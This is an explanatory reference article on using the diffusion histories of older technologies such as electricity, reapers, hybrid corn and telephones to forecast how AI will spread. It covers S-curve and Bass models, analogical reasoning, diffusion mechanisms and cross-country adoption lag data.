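# When a past technology's history is a valid guide to how AI will spread

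## What it means to forecast one technology from another's history

Forecasting by historical analogy uses the record of an older technology to predict how a new one will spread. The forecaster picks a reference technology, such as electricity, the telephone or the personal computer, finds how long it took to reach some level of use, and assumes that the new technology will follow a similar path. Manufacturers have long estimated the sales of unlaunched products this way. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, economists, technology companies and their critics have applied the method to artificial intelligence and drawn opposite conclusions from the same few cases.

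People who think AI is spreading fast usually compare it with household goods. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) calls AI the "fastest-spreading technology in human history" because more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools within three years, a faster start than the internet, the personal computer or the smartphone had. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, compares AI with electricity, which took about four decades to reach 70% of American households. It concludes that people have very plausibly adopted AI faster than almost any earlier technology.

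Electricity is also the usual example for the view that AI's effects will come slowly. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on his work with Sayash Kapoor, uses the electrification of factories as his historical model and expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, compares AI with the computer and expects AI to add less to productivity growth.

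Nobody in this dispute is wrong about the history of electricity. Microsoft and Narayanan could both be right, because Microsoft counts people who have opened an AI tool at least once, while Narayanan is describing AI's effect on the economy.

### Three quantities

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of possible users over time. Economists distinguish adoption, the share of possible users who use the technology at all, from intensity of use, which is how much each adopter uses it. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) gives the kilowatt-hours of electricity a country consumes per head as an example of a measure of intensity. Both differ from the productivity effect, which is the change in output per hour that the technology causes.

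A technology can be adopted decades before it raises productivity much. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft along the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft and belts had adopted electricity, yet gained little. The larger gain came when owners put a small motor on every machine, because the machines could then be arranged in the order of the work instead of in line with the shaft. That required new layouts, often new buildings, and workers with different habits. American cities had commercial power stations from the early 1880s, but factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

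Narayanan compares early estimates of the three quantities for generative AI. About 40% of American adults use it, it is used in 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and it raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. A forecaster who infers the productivity gain from the share of adults using it will be badly wrong. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter of the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2026 report, makes the general point that if half of all firms have adopted a technology but most of them barely use it, the adoption figure is a poor guide to the economic impact.

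Adoption figures from different periods are also hard to compare because adopting a technology can take more money and effort in one period than in another. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor recall how households came to the internet in the 1990s. The price of a computer put people off at first, so they tried the internet at work or at a friend's house and bought a machine when prices fell. They used the slow, expensive connection sparingly, then more as it improved. By the time such a household counted as an adopter, it had already spent money and learned something. A free chatbot account is evidence of much less, since anyone with a phone can open one on the day they hear of it. A 40% adoption rate for chatbots therefore reflects much less spending and learning than a 40% rate for home internet.

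Electricity and computers appeal as models for AI partly because economists class them as general-purpose technologies. Such a technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in 1995, and others have since added to or rearranged the criteria. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) use the three criteria above and conclude that AI appears to meet them all.

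Classing AI as a general-purpose technology tells a forecaster little about how fast it will spread. If wide diffusion is one of the criteria for the category, it is circular to argue that AI will spread widely because it belongs there. General-purpose technologies also differ in ways that affect timing. Railways and electricity grids required large sunk investments before anyone benefited from them, whereas buyers of computers could invest a little at a time. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, studied five general-purpose technologies to see what they implied for 5G mobile networks, and warn against assuming that a new one will go through the same stages in the same order.

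### The S-curve and the Bass model

Adoption, of the three quantities, has the most regular history. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches plotted the share of American corn acreage that farmers had planted with hybrid seed, state by state, and found curves in the shape of a stretched S: slow, then fast, then levelling off. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic,

Y(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

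where Y is the share of possible users who have adopted by time t, K is the ceiling that adoption approaches, b sets the speed, and a slides the whole curve earlier or later. Adoption reaches half its ceiling at t = −a/b, which is also when it grows fastest.

The formula fits many finished histories well but is much less useful early in a technology's spread. While adoption is still low, Y is very nearly K·e^(a + bt), so a higher ceiling (K) has the same effect on the curve as an earlier start (a larger a). Forecasters therefore cannot tell from a few years of data where a new technology will level off, which is a large part of why they turn to old ones. WIPO adds that some technologies spread in several waves, as improved versions replace earlier ones, and that the S-curve describes a path without explaining it. Fink and colleagues cite work by the economist Diego Comin and co-authors, who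 found that a technology's path in a country typically stops looking logistic once the measure includes how much each adopter uses it.

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, gave the S-curve a mechanism in 1969. His model says that

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

where F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The term (1 − F) is the people still to come. In a short interval, each of them adopts at a rate with two parts. The coefficient p is independent adoption: people who buy because of an advertisement or their own curiosity, whatever others do. The coefficient q is imitation, and its effect grows with F, since more users mean more people to copy. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, point out that q can also pick up something other than copying. More adopters attract more complementary products,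 such as apps for a smartphone, and these make the thing itself worth more. With p at zero the equation turns into the logistic, and somebody has to be using the technology already or it never starts.

New adoption is fastest when F = (q − p)/2q, and the time this takes from launch is ln(q/p)/(p + q). Suppose, for illustration, that time runs in years, p is 0.03 and q is 0.38. Then ln(0.38/0.03) is about 2.54, and dividing by 0.41 gives a peak after about 6.2 years. Now lower p to 0.01 and leave imitation alone:

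| | p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | p = 0.01, q = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted after 1 year | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Adopted after 5 years | 33% | 13% |
| New adoption peaks after | 6.2 years | 9.3 years |
| Adopted at the peak | 46% | 49% |

A gap of two or three percentage points in the first year becomes a gap of twenty by the fifth.

The simplest analogical forecast takes p and q from a reference technology and uses them to project the new one's adoption. Goodwin and colleagues describe how Bass did this for satellite television in the 1990s. He and his co-authors asked managers whether subscriptions would follow the pattern of colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s. The managers said cable, so the forecast used cable's coefficients. Bass called this "guessing by analogy". Most researchers advise borrowing only p and q, which fix the shape of the curve, and estimating the number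 of eventual buyers from surveys, population data or judgment. The borrowed curve will peak too soon if the reference technology's records begin some years after its launch, because the product then appears to have started with many buyers.

### When the comparison holds

Choosing cable over colour television was a judgment that cable resembled satellite more. This is the start of an argument from analogy, which holds that if one thing resembles another in certain known respects and the first has some further feature, the second probably has it too. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) shows why an argument of this form can still fail. Among swans, being the same colour has the same logical properties as being the same length has among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect line segments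 of one length to do so, because these shared properties have nothing to do with why swans flock.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse dealt with this in 1966 by drawing the analogy as a table, the familiar case in one column and the new case in the other. Relations across the table are similarities between the two cases. Relations down a column are the connections within one case, for instance between a planet's atmosphere and its having life. Hesse required the connections down the column to be causal, and she required that nobody has shown an essential property or cause in the familiar case to be missing from the new one. (She also wanted the similarities to be observable ones. Bartha rejects that condition, since plenty of good analogies in physics rest on shared equations.)

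Bartha thought that Hesse and the textbooks still relied too much on similarities between the two cases. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* summarises his "articulation model" as focusing on the link between the properties the cases share and the one being predicted. The forecaster must state that link for the familiar case, have reason to think it could hold in the new case, and know of no difference that breaks it.

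Under this test, whether electricity is a valid guide to AI depends on what is being forecast. Homes took decades to get electricity largely because somebody had to build a grid and wire each house. Chatbots run over an internet and on devices that people already had, which WIPO gives as the reason they arrived quickly almost everywhere. This difference removes the cause of the delay, so the four decades of household electrification are no guide to how soon people will first use AI. Factories were delayed by the need to reorganise work. Here the analogy holds, at least at first inspection, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that firms using AI face the same need, along with laws and institutions that change slowly.

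A forecast based on another technology's history holds only until someone shows a relevant difference between the two technologies. WIPO's own chapter offers one candidate. Large language models make knowledge easier to find, interpret and adapt, which may speed up diffusion itself. Electric motors gave managers no such help in redesigning their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the bottlenecks lie outside the technology, in regulation and coordination, where a better model is of limited help. The forecast depends on this disagreement, and the history of electricity cannot settle it because electricity lacked the disputed feature. Frey also points to a difference, but one that would hold AI back. He argues that AI creates a bottleneck that personal computers and the internet largely avoided. If he is right, the productivity boom of the late 1990s is not a valid guide to AI's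 effects.

Bartha distinguishes showing that a hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously from showing that it has a particular probability, and many good analogies do only the first. Factories needed time to reorganise, which is a decent reason to expect a delay with AI but a poor reason to expect that delay to last forty years.

### One case or many

Hesse's causal condition is arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory was attracted to points and resembled lightning in a dozen other ways. He was right, although he knew only that these features occurred together and had no causal account of why. A statistical regularity can sometimes stand in for a known cause. But a single technology cannot establish a regularity, so a forecaster who does not know why electricity spread as it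 did needs to look at many technologies.

Forecasting one technology from another's history raises the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes with different records, and nothing in the case itself determines which class is the right one. ChatGPT is a consumer product, a piece of software, a free website and an office tool. Epoch's researchers compared it with household technologies from electricity to the microwave oven. Extending the historical trend to 2022 gave about eight years to reach 10% of users and thirteen to reach 70%, far slower than ChatGPT actually spread. They concede that notable consumer electronics may not be the most informative class. They also fitted the trend only to technologies that eventually reached 70% of households, which excludes any that stalled earlier. Such a trend can indicate how fast AI would spread if it reaches nearly everyone, but not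 whether it will.

Choosing a different class of technologies for comparison does not remove the difficulty. Epoch's researchers also compare ChatGPT with internet services such as Instagram, Spotify and Netflix, a comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor call misleading. Social networks are nearly useless until one's friends join, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix launched with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. The measured speed also depends on the starting date. Epoch counts from the release of ChatGPT, and notes that counting from GPT-3, its 2020 predecessor, would add only two years, while counting from the first language models would stretch the diffusion to several decades.

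Within a chosen class, a forecaster can copy one member or use them all. In the worked example above, a reference technology with p at 0.03 puts the peak at 6.2 years, and another with p at 0.01 puts it at 9.3. Averaging the two coefficients gives 7.4 years, while keeping both gives a range of 6.2 to 9.3 years. The range better reflects the uncertainty, but it is harder to use when scheduling an order for factory equipment. According to Goodwin and colleagues, enlarging the set filters out the peculiarities of individual cases but also brings in cases that resemble the target less. People who pick a single case by judgment tend to choose one that is recent, easily recalled or superficially similar, and then keep it even after someone offers them a better one.

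In *AI is (not) the new*, three Google researchers, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), propose a more careful way of choosing comparisons. They criticise "gestalt analogies", which convey how big a change is without saying which property the two technologies share. Calling AI the new printing press, for example, could be a claim about the number of copies, the loss of authority by those who used to control knowledge, or the speed of cultural change. They ask anyone making such a comparison to name the site of human practice where the technology acts, the logic by which it organises what it acts on, and the technical mechanism that puts that logic into effect. The site matters because the same mechanism can have different effects in different places. The telegraph sped up news reporting, and in the commodity markets it helped to create modern financial speculation.

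Forecasters separate structural consequences, which follow from a technology's mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. Printing made thousands of identical copies possible, which was a structural consequence. The break-up of the Catholic Church was contingent because it also depended on vernacular translations and the protection of local princes. Only structural consequences should be expected to recur wherever the mechanism does.

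Qadri and colleagues write about culture and governance, and they do not test their distinction on forecasts of how fast a technology spreads. It is still useful for such forecasts, because a figure like "four decades to 70% of households" reflects both what wiring a country requires and what American utilities, governments and families happened to do. Qadri and colleagues admit that the line between the two is open to dispute. The opacity of AI systems, for example, could follow from the mechanism or from a failure to invest in understanding it. The delay in electrifying factories raises a similar doubt. If owners waited because electric production is not profitable until the work is reorganised, firms adopting AI may have to wait as well. If they waited because they had steam engines they had already paid for, a new firm with no old equipment to write off could move much sooner.

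## Why technologies spread at different speeds, and the seven criteria that follow

A delay in an old technology's history is likely to recur with a new one only if its cause does, so a forecaster needs to know what causes such delays. Economists have several explanations for slow diffusion. People may wait until the technology is profitable, until they see it work for somebody else, or until enough other people have it. Each explanation suggests traits that a forecaster can look up before choosing a reference technology.

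### Thresholds: who finds it worth the money

Obed Hussey and Cyrus McCormick patented mechanical reapers, horse-drawn machines for cutting grain, in 1833 and 1834, but American farmers did not buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s. *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016) recounts the traditional explanation, that the Crimean War cut off Russian grain and drove up the price of wheat. In the 1960s the economist Paul David offered another. A reaper cost the same on any farm, but the wages it saved rose with every acre it cut, so it paid only above a certain acreage. David argued that most American farms were too small.

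Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, sets out the arithmetic. A farmer who buys a reaper at price C bears a yearly cost of

c = (d + r/2) × C

where d is the share of its value that the machine loses each year and r is the interest rate. Interest counts at half because, over the machine's life, the farmer has on average half the price tied up in it. If the reaper saves L days of labour per acre and a day's labour costs w, the farmer breaks even at

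S = c / (w × L)

acres of grain. Farmers with more than S acres buy a reaper, and the rest go on cutting by hand.

A hypothetical county has 100 farms. Five have 10 acres of grain, fifteen have 20, thirty have 30, thirty have 40, fifteen have 50 and five have 60. A reaper lasts ten years (so d is 0.1), interest is 10%, labour costs $1 a day, and the machine saves half a day of labour per acre. The reaper's yearly cost is then 15% of its price.

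| Price of a reaper | Yearly cost | Threshold | Farms that buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 | $27.00 | 54 acres | 5 |
| $150 | $22.50 | 45 acres | 20 |
| $120 | $18.00 | 36 acres | 50 |
| $90 | $13.50 | 27 acres | 80 |
| $60 | $9.00 | 18 acres | 95 |

Although the price falls by the same $30 each time, purchases follow an S-curve because most farms are of middling size and the falling threshold reaches them at about the same time. This happens even though no farmer in this county learns anything from a neighbour. Higher wages have the same effect as a lower price. With reapers at $150, raising the wage from $1 to $1.25 lowers the threshold from 45 acres to 36 and increases the number of buyers from 20 to 50.

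David thought wages were the main thing that changed in the 1850s, when railway building made labour scarce in the Midwest. He put the threshold at 46 acres at the start of the decade, according to *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, a student paper that reviews the dispute. The threshold was 21 acres above the average farm's grain acreage in 1849–53, but only 5 acres above it in the next four years.

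Pomfret objected to using the average farm size. In the imaginary county, the average farm has 35 acres, which is below the threshold when a reaper costs $120, yet half the farms buy one. Pomfret used the full range of farm sizes in Ontario and ranked the causes differently. Better designs mattered most, followed by growth in grain acreage per farm, while wages and prices mattered less.

Another economist, Alan Olmstead, disputed David's assumption that each farmer bought alone. In a sample of McCormick's customers from the 1850s, a quarter had bought jointly. Two neighbours with 30 acres each would together exceed a 45-acre threshold. In *The Diffusion of the Reaper*, Olmstead (1979) adds that correcting two of David's figures roughly doubles the threshold. These objections undermine David's estimate of the threshold but not the idea that there was one.

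Sharing also shows that capital intensity, the amount somebody must spend on durable equipment before anyone can use the technology, has to be measured separately for the user and the owner. Threshing machines cost $500 to $1,000, several times as much as reapers, and needed nine men. Few farmers in the Midwest owned one. Travelling crews brought the machine and charged about five cents a bushel, so a farmer could use a thresher without buying any equipment, though the crew's owner still had to buy the machine. Farmers faced the same choice between buying and hiring with combine harvesters a century later, and Smith (1961) notes in *Buying Versus Renting a Combine* that hiring was cheaper below a certain acreage. Cloud computing similarly let small firms treat computing as a running cost, as Cave and colleagues point out.

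Users' capital cost determines who can start using a technology, while suppliers' capital cost limits how much service they can sell and matters most once existing capacity is full. Early mobile phone networks, for example, ran short of radio spectrum. Digital equipment carried far more calls on the same spectrum, and a 2001 study found that this added capacity did more than prices to spread mobile phones across Europe in the 1990s.

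Even a farmer above the threshold may be right to wait. *Adoption of New Technology* (Hall and Khan, 2003), a review that includes that study, treats the decision as a choice between adopting now and adopting later. Buyers cannot recover most of the cost if the technology disappoints them, so it makes sense to wait until the expected benefit is some way above the cost. For example, many American car-parts suppliers stood to gain a lot from computer-controlled machine tools, but fewer than half of those without stable customers adopted them. Once a firm has bought the machine, it has little reason to go back, because it cannot recover the cost. People who rent have less reason to wait or to keep using the technology, so an early count of users is weaker evidence of lasting adoption when the technology is rented.

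### Contagion: seeing it work

Contagion models drop the assumption, made in the imaginary county, that every farmer knew what a reaper could do. All potential users may stand to gain equally from a technology, but each hears of it, or comes to trust it, only through someone who already uses it. This is imitation in Bass's sense, and it also produces an S-curve.

A forecaster therefore cannot tell why an old technology spread as it did from the shape of its adoption curve. The reason matters for the new technology, because a price cut will speed up adoption if people are waiting for the technology to be worth its price, but may do little if they have not heard of it.

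Profit and the size of the investment, as well as contagion, help explain why some technologies spread faster than others. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) compared the logistic curves of different states and farming districts and attributed their differences in speed and ceiling largely to profit. Farmers switched faster and more completely where hybrid seed added most to their income. Edwin Mansfield found a similar pattern in 1961 among firms in coal, steel, brewing and railways. Firms were more likely to adopt an innovation when more of their competitors already had it, when it was more profitable and when it required less investment.

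The differences in when adoption began had another cause. Breeders had to develop hybrids suited to each area, and seed companies entered the most promising markets first. Farmers in the South started late mainly because nobody was yet selling them suitable seed. Replicability is therefore one of the criteria. It measures how cheaply suppliers can provide another unit without redesigning it for each place or user.

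Both theories include profit, but the seven criteria leave it out because a forecaster cannot measure it for a technology that hardly anyone has used. The criteria describe what has to be in place before users can benefit. Two technologies may match on all seven and still spread at different speeds because one is more useful.

### Network effects: critical mass

The benefit of some technologies depends on how many people have them. A telephone, for example, is useless to its first owner until someone else has one. Hall and Khan call this a direct network effect and distinguish it from indirect network effects, which work through complementary products such as smartphone apps.

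The economist Jeffrey Rohlfs analysed the telephone case in 1974, and a simple version of his model shows how such a technology can stall. Rank all possible users evenly from 0 to 1 by how much they care about making calls. To a person at position i a telephone is worth i × n, where n is the share of people who have one. Those for whom i × n is at least the price p will subscribe, and they make up a share 1 − p/n of the population. Adoption stops changing when that share equals n, which gives

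n(1 − n) = p

Let the price be 0.16, on the same scale as the value. The equation then has two solutions, 20%, which is the critical mass, and 80%. If 25% of people start with a telephone, it is worth having for 36%. Once 36% have one, it is worth having for 56%, then 71%, then 78%, and adoption settles at 80%. But if only 18% start with one, it is worth having for just 11%, and at 11% it is worth having for nobody. Adoption then falls to zero, even though 80% of people would pay for a telephone if the others did.

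Cutting the price to 0.09 lowers the critical mass to 10% and raises the ceiling to 90%. At any price above 0.25 the equation has no solution, and the network fails however many early users it has. In Bass's equation, by contrast, any number of early users is enough to start growth. Adoption of a network technology can therefore stay flat for a long time and then jump, and a smooth curve fitted to the flat stretch will miss the jump. Cave and colleagues use the economists' term "excess inertia" for a technology that stays on the flat stretch or fails there.

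Critical mass is seldom a fixed percentage of a whole country, since people mostly want to reach the people they know. Ryan and Tucker (2012), in *Heterogeneity and the Dynamics of Technology Adoption*, studied video calling inside one multinational firm and found that employees differed greatly in how burdensome adoption was for them and how much they gained when colleagues adopted. A few well-chosen people may therefore contribute more to critical mass than many others. A single large buyer can also provide it. Researchers found that American banks with many branches installed cash machines sooner in the 1970s, and noted that a large bank's customers could expect to find machines in more places.

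### Replicability, permission and existing networks

Research on energy technology explains why replicability should matter. In 2020 Charlie Wilson, Arnulf Grubler and colleagues distinguished "granular" technologies, which come in small, cheap units, from "lumpy" ones such as power stations. A small unit puts less money at risk, so more people can afford to try it. Factories make small units in large numbers and improve with repetition, which lowers the price, whereas builders of large plants repeat the work a few times a decade, at a different site each time. Small units also wear out sooner, and their owners replace them with improved versions.

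Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt (2020) instead emphasise how complex a technology is and how much suppliers must customise it. Solar panels are simple and the same everywhere, while nuclear plants are complex and builders must adapt them to each site and to national rules. By their account, small size alone does not make a technology spread quickly. Corn seed is small and cheap, but it spread region by region because breeders had to adapt it. High replicability does not guarantee speed either. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, solar panels took more than half a century to win a noticeable share of the market. For much of that time they were too expensive for most uses.

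Genetically modified crops need local breeding too, as well as a regulator's approval. WIPO puts the average time from discovery to approval at 16.5 years. A regulatory chokepoint is a body that can withhold permission to use the technology. If it rules once, before the first sale, the S-curve starts later but need not be flatter, whereas if it rules on every site or user, the delay recurs and the curve also flattens. Genetically modified cotton took roughly ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States but only five in South Africa, a difference WIPO attributes partly to simpler approval.

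Organizations that control payment can also slow a technology's spread. American hospitals were less likely to buy MRI scanners where insurers that restrict the use of expensive procedures had a larger share of the market. Regulators can also speed up adoption unintentionally. In the mid-twentieth century, American regulators limited price competition between airlines, so the airlines competed by buying new aircraft, and new models spread quickly.

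Electric cars need charging stations, while a service that runs over the internet can use cables and devices people already have. Using existing infrastructure avoids two delays, because suppliers need not build a network first and users need not buy equipment. It also avoids a problem of critical mass, since firms are reluctant to build chargers before there are drivers, and drivers are reluctant to buy cars before there are chargers. The advantage lasts only while the old network has spare capacity. An old network can be a handicap when a new technology cannot run on it, because the owner must convert or abandon the network. Hall and Khan suggest that mobile phones spread relatively quickly in developing countries partly because those countries developed late and their terrain made wired networks expensive.

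### Reorganisation and improvement

Suppose a firm can rent software for $1,000 a year. The software saves $1,500 a year if the staff work as before, and $10,000 a year if the firm redesigns its work around it at a one-off cost of $40,000. Renting pays at once, so the firm adopts the software in the first year. The redesign takes nearly five years to pay for itself, and a manager who doubts the estimate will wait, perhaps until a competitor has shown that it works. If every firm in an industry rents the software but delays the redesign, adoption reaches 100% while productivity barely rises.

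Complementary reorganisation means the changes in work, skills and management that users must make before a technology pays off in full. Paul David argued that the electric motor required such changes, and Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt later found a similar pattern in American firms' use of computers. Users need the right skills, and across a large group of richer countries between 1970 and 1990, investment in computers was higher where people had more schooling. Large old firms can find reorganising harder than small new ones, because their staff and equipment suit the old methods.

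The last criterion is improvement during diffusion. Griliches later remarked that his logistic curve treated time as essentially exogenous, so adoption rises as the years pass and the equation doesn't account for the seed getting better or cheaper. That would have been a serious omission for the reaper. McCormick sold two machines in 1840 and later admitted that they were not very useful. By 1859, when the family firm made and sold more than 5,000, the machine was much better. Some of this improvement comes from diffusion itself. Hall (2003) describes how people who use an invention in new settings learn things that feed back into its design.

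Improvement usually speeds adoption by lowering the threshold, but not always. A buyer who expects a better model next year has a reason to wait. Makers of the old technology may improve it in response, as the economist Nathan Rosenberg observed in 1972. If new versions arrive too quickly, users never have time to build anything lasting on any of them, which Cave and colleagues call "excess volatility". Rapid improvement can therefore raise adoption while delaying the productivity effect.

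### The seven criteria in one table

The last column names the quantity each criterion affects most directly. Anything that holds back adoption also delays the other two quantities, because people must have a technology before they can gain from it.

| Criterion | What to measure | Effect on speed | Quantity it mainly governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital intensity, users | Spending on equipment before first use, compared with the yearly saving; whether users can rent or share | High cost slows | Adoption |
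| Capital intensity, suppliers | Investment and building time for each added unit of capacity | High cost slows, mostly once capacity is full | Intensity of use; adoption too if there is no capacity to begin with |
| Network effects | How much one user gains from another; the size of group in which use sustains itself | Slow below critical mass, fast above it | Adoption |
| Replicability | Cost of the smallest useful unit; hours of redesign for each new place or user | High replicability speeds | Adoption, and intensity where each new use needs its own redesign |
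| Regulatory chokepoint | Number of permissions, time each takes, and whether they recur with each user | Usually slows, and can stop diffusion | Adoption and intensity in the regulated uses |
| Complementary reorganisation | Spending on training and redesign for each dollar spent on the technology | A large need slows | Productivity effect, then intensity |
| Inherited infrastructure | Share of possible users who already have the network and devices; spare capacity | Speeds | Adoption |
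| Improvement during diffusion | Yearly change in price and quality, compared with the best alternative | Usually speeds adoption; can delay gains | All three |

Some of these criteria are easy to measure, such as what a device costs or how many homes have a connection. The need for reorganisation is much harder to estimate in advance, because nobody knows what it involves until some firms have reorganised.

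### A rule for judging an analogy

The following rule is this reference's own synthesis. Bartha requires the forecaster to state what links the shared properties to the prediction, and the rule applies that requirement to the mechanisms above. The forecaster first chooses the quantity to forecast, then compares the two technologies only on the criteria that govern it.

- If they match, the old technology's history is a guide to that quantity.
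- If they differ, and every difference pushes the same way, the history gives a bound. When the new technology has all the advantages, it should take no longer than the old one did. When it has all the disadvantages, it should take at least as long.
- If the differences push in opposite directions, the history says little about timing, unless the forecaster can show that one difference is much larger than the others.

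Someone in the 1980s might have used the history of hybrid corn to forecast how long genetically modified crops would take to reach farmers. Both needed local breeding, but only the modified crops needed a regulator's approval, which slowed them. On the other hand, modified seed could be sold through an existing seed trade, while hybrid corn had to wait for seed companies to enter each area. The time hybrid corn took would be a lower bound for modified crops if approval were the only difference, but the existing seed trade makes that bound invalid.

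The forecaster can do better by splitting the history into stages. The approval process is a better guide than hybrid corn to the years before the first sale. Once farmers can buy the new seed, hybrid corn is a reasonable guide to how fast they adopt it, because the two technologies then look much more alike. In each case the farmer buys seed, needs no new machinery and can try it on one field.

A matching technology's history is a relevant guide but not an exact one. Wars, slumps and one company's mistakes can affect how fast any single technology spreads, so even a bound taken from one case can be off by some years. The rule also depends on judgment about what counts as a match. Two people can disagree about whether a $500 device and a $2,000 device differ enough to matter, and the rule does not settle that, though it does require them to say which criterion they disagree about.

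### Testing the rule on past forecasts

Choosing a good reference technology is easy once the outcome is known, so a fair test of a past forecast uses only information available on the forecast date. This applies to choosing the reference technology, rating both technologies on each criterion, and setting the starting date and assumed ceiling. The candidates should also include technologies that had failed or stalled by then.

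David explained the reaper's spread in hindsight and did not offer his account as a forecast. He worked out the threshold from the wages and machine prices of the 1850s. A forecaster in 1845 would have known the price of a reaper, the rough size of farms and that McCormick had sold 29 machines in 1843, but could not have known about the Crimean War, the demand for railway labour in the Midwest or the better reapers to come. That forecaster could soundly have predicted that adoption would stay low until prices, wages or the machine changed, because few farms were large enough to justify buying a reaper at 1845 prices.

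The same care applies to regulation and to improvements in the technology. A forecaster can know that a regulator exists, how long its past decisions took, and how fast the technology has improved in recent years, but not what the regulator will decide or what breakthroughs will come later.

A forecast copied from a matching history fails if it is far from the outcome, and a bound fails if the outcome falls on the wrong side of it. The answer that a history is little guide cannot fail, so a tester should also count how often the rule gives that answer, because a rule that always gave it would never be wrong but would be useless.

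Even a careful test involves some hindsight, because economists worked out these mechanisms by studying reapers, corn, telephones and electric motors. The criteria are therefore bound to fit those histories fairly well. Success on a technology that played no part in the theories is stronger evidence for the rule.

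## What comparisons across many technologies show

Griliches studied one crop and David studied one machine, but economists have since assembled records of dozens of technologies in more than a hundred countries. Most of those technologies weren't used to develop the theories of diffusion, so a forecaster can use the records to check whether the traits that should speed diffusion actually do, and how much diffusion varies between technologies.

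### How economists estimate when a technology arrived

Historical statistics usually give the amount of a technology in use, such as telegrams sent or tons of shipping, rather than the year it arrived. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated arrival dates for 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, a technology reached a country 45 years after its invention, a gap economists call the adoption lag.

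They inferred the dates from the shape of each country's curve. In their model a technology comes in successive versions, and each extra version a country takes up raises its use. The second version makes a much bigger proportional difference than the fiftieth, so use grows fast just after arrival and then slows. Leaving out an adjustment for output per head, the equation is

m = h + y + g·t + c·ln(t − T)

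where m is the logarithm of the amount in use, y is the logarithm of national income, t is the year and T is the year of arrival. The height of the curve, h, differs between countries. Comin and Hobijn estimated the trend g and the constant c from American data and assumed that both are the same everywhere.

Suppose c is 1, and a technology reached one country in 1900 and another in 1940. In 1950 the last term adds about 2% a year to the early country's use of the technology and 10% to the late country's. By 1960 it adds 1.7% and 5%. Growth that halves within ten years therefore indicates that the technology arrived recently, whether the country uses a lot of it or a little.

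Comin and Hobijn (2008), in a draft of the same paper, give steam and motor ships as an example. They measure each country's lag from 1788, the year of the first American steamboat patent, and date the ships' arrival to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Japan got the ships a generation after Argentina but went on to run more of them. That difference shows up in the height of the curve, not in the lag. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) uses the height to estimate intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries.

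Arrival dates inferred this way can be badly wrong. For nearly a third of the 1,278 country-technology combinations in the 2008 draft, the inferred arrival came more than ten years before the technology was invented. Sometimes the data were too noisy to show a bend. In some African countries, civil war or decolonisation bent the curve the wrong way. In other cases, the records began so long after the arrival that the curve was already nearly straight. Comin and Hobijn discarded all these cases.

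A short lag does not imply high adoption. The personal computer's lag of 14 years means that computers had reached a typical country after 14 years, though most of its people may still have had none.

### Forty-one years, with a wide spread

Fink and colleagues extended this work for WIPO to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. The mean lag they found is 41 years, with a standard deviation of 35. They kept only the estimates that were plausible and precise, 57% of the total.

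| Technology | Event that starts the clock | Mean lag (years) | Countries kept, of those with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | First American steamboat patent, 1788 | 119 | 38 of 63 |
| Telegraph | Morse's invention, 1835 | 51 | 29 of 68 |
| Telephone | Bell's invention, 1876 | 51 | 49 of 139 |
| Electricity | First commercial power station, 1882 | 49 | 73 of 118 |
| Cars | First vehicle with an internal combustion engine, 1885 | 39 | 60 of 121 |
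| Solar power | Silicon cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | 56 | 35 of 62 |
| Kidney transplants | First successful operation, 1954 | 14 | 24 of 27 |
| Mobile phones | First call from a portable phone, 1973 | 14 | 71 of 73 |
| Personal computers | First computer with a microprocessor, 1973 | 14 | 63 of 64 |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 | 21 of 26 |
| Wind power | First reliable multi-megawatt turbine, 1978 | 23 | 32 of 53 |
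| Internet | TCP/IP protocol, 1983 | 6 | 43 of 45 |
| 2G networks | Launch in Finland, 1991 | 8 | 23 of 110 |
| 3G networks | Launch in Japan, 2001 | 7 | 43 of 87 |
| 4G networks | Launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 | 32 of 54 |

The telephone's 51-year average covers about a third of the countries that have telephone statistics. Countries also varied widely around the averages. Electricity took 49 years on average, but a tenth of countries had it within 19 years and another tenth waited more than 71.

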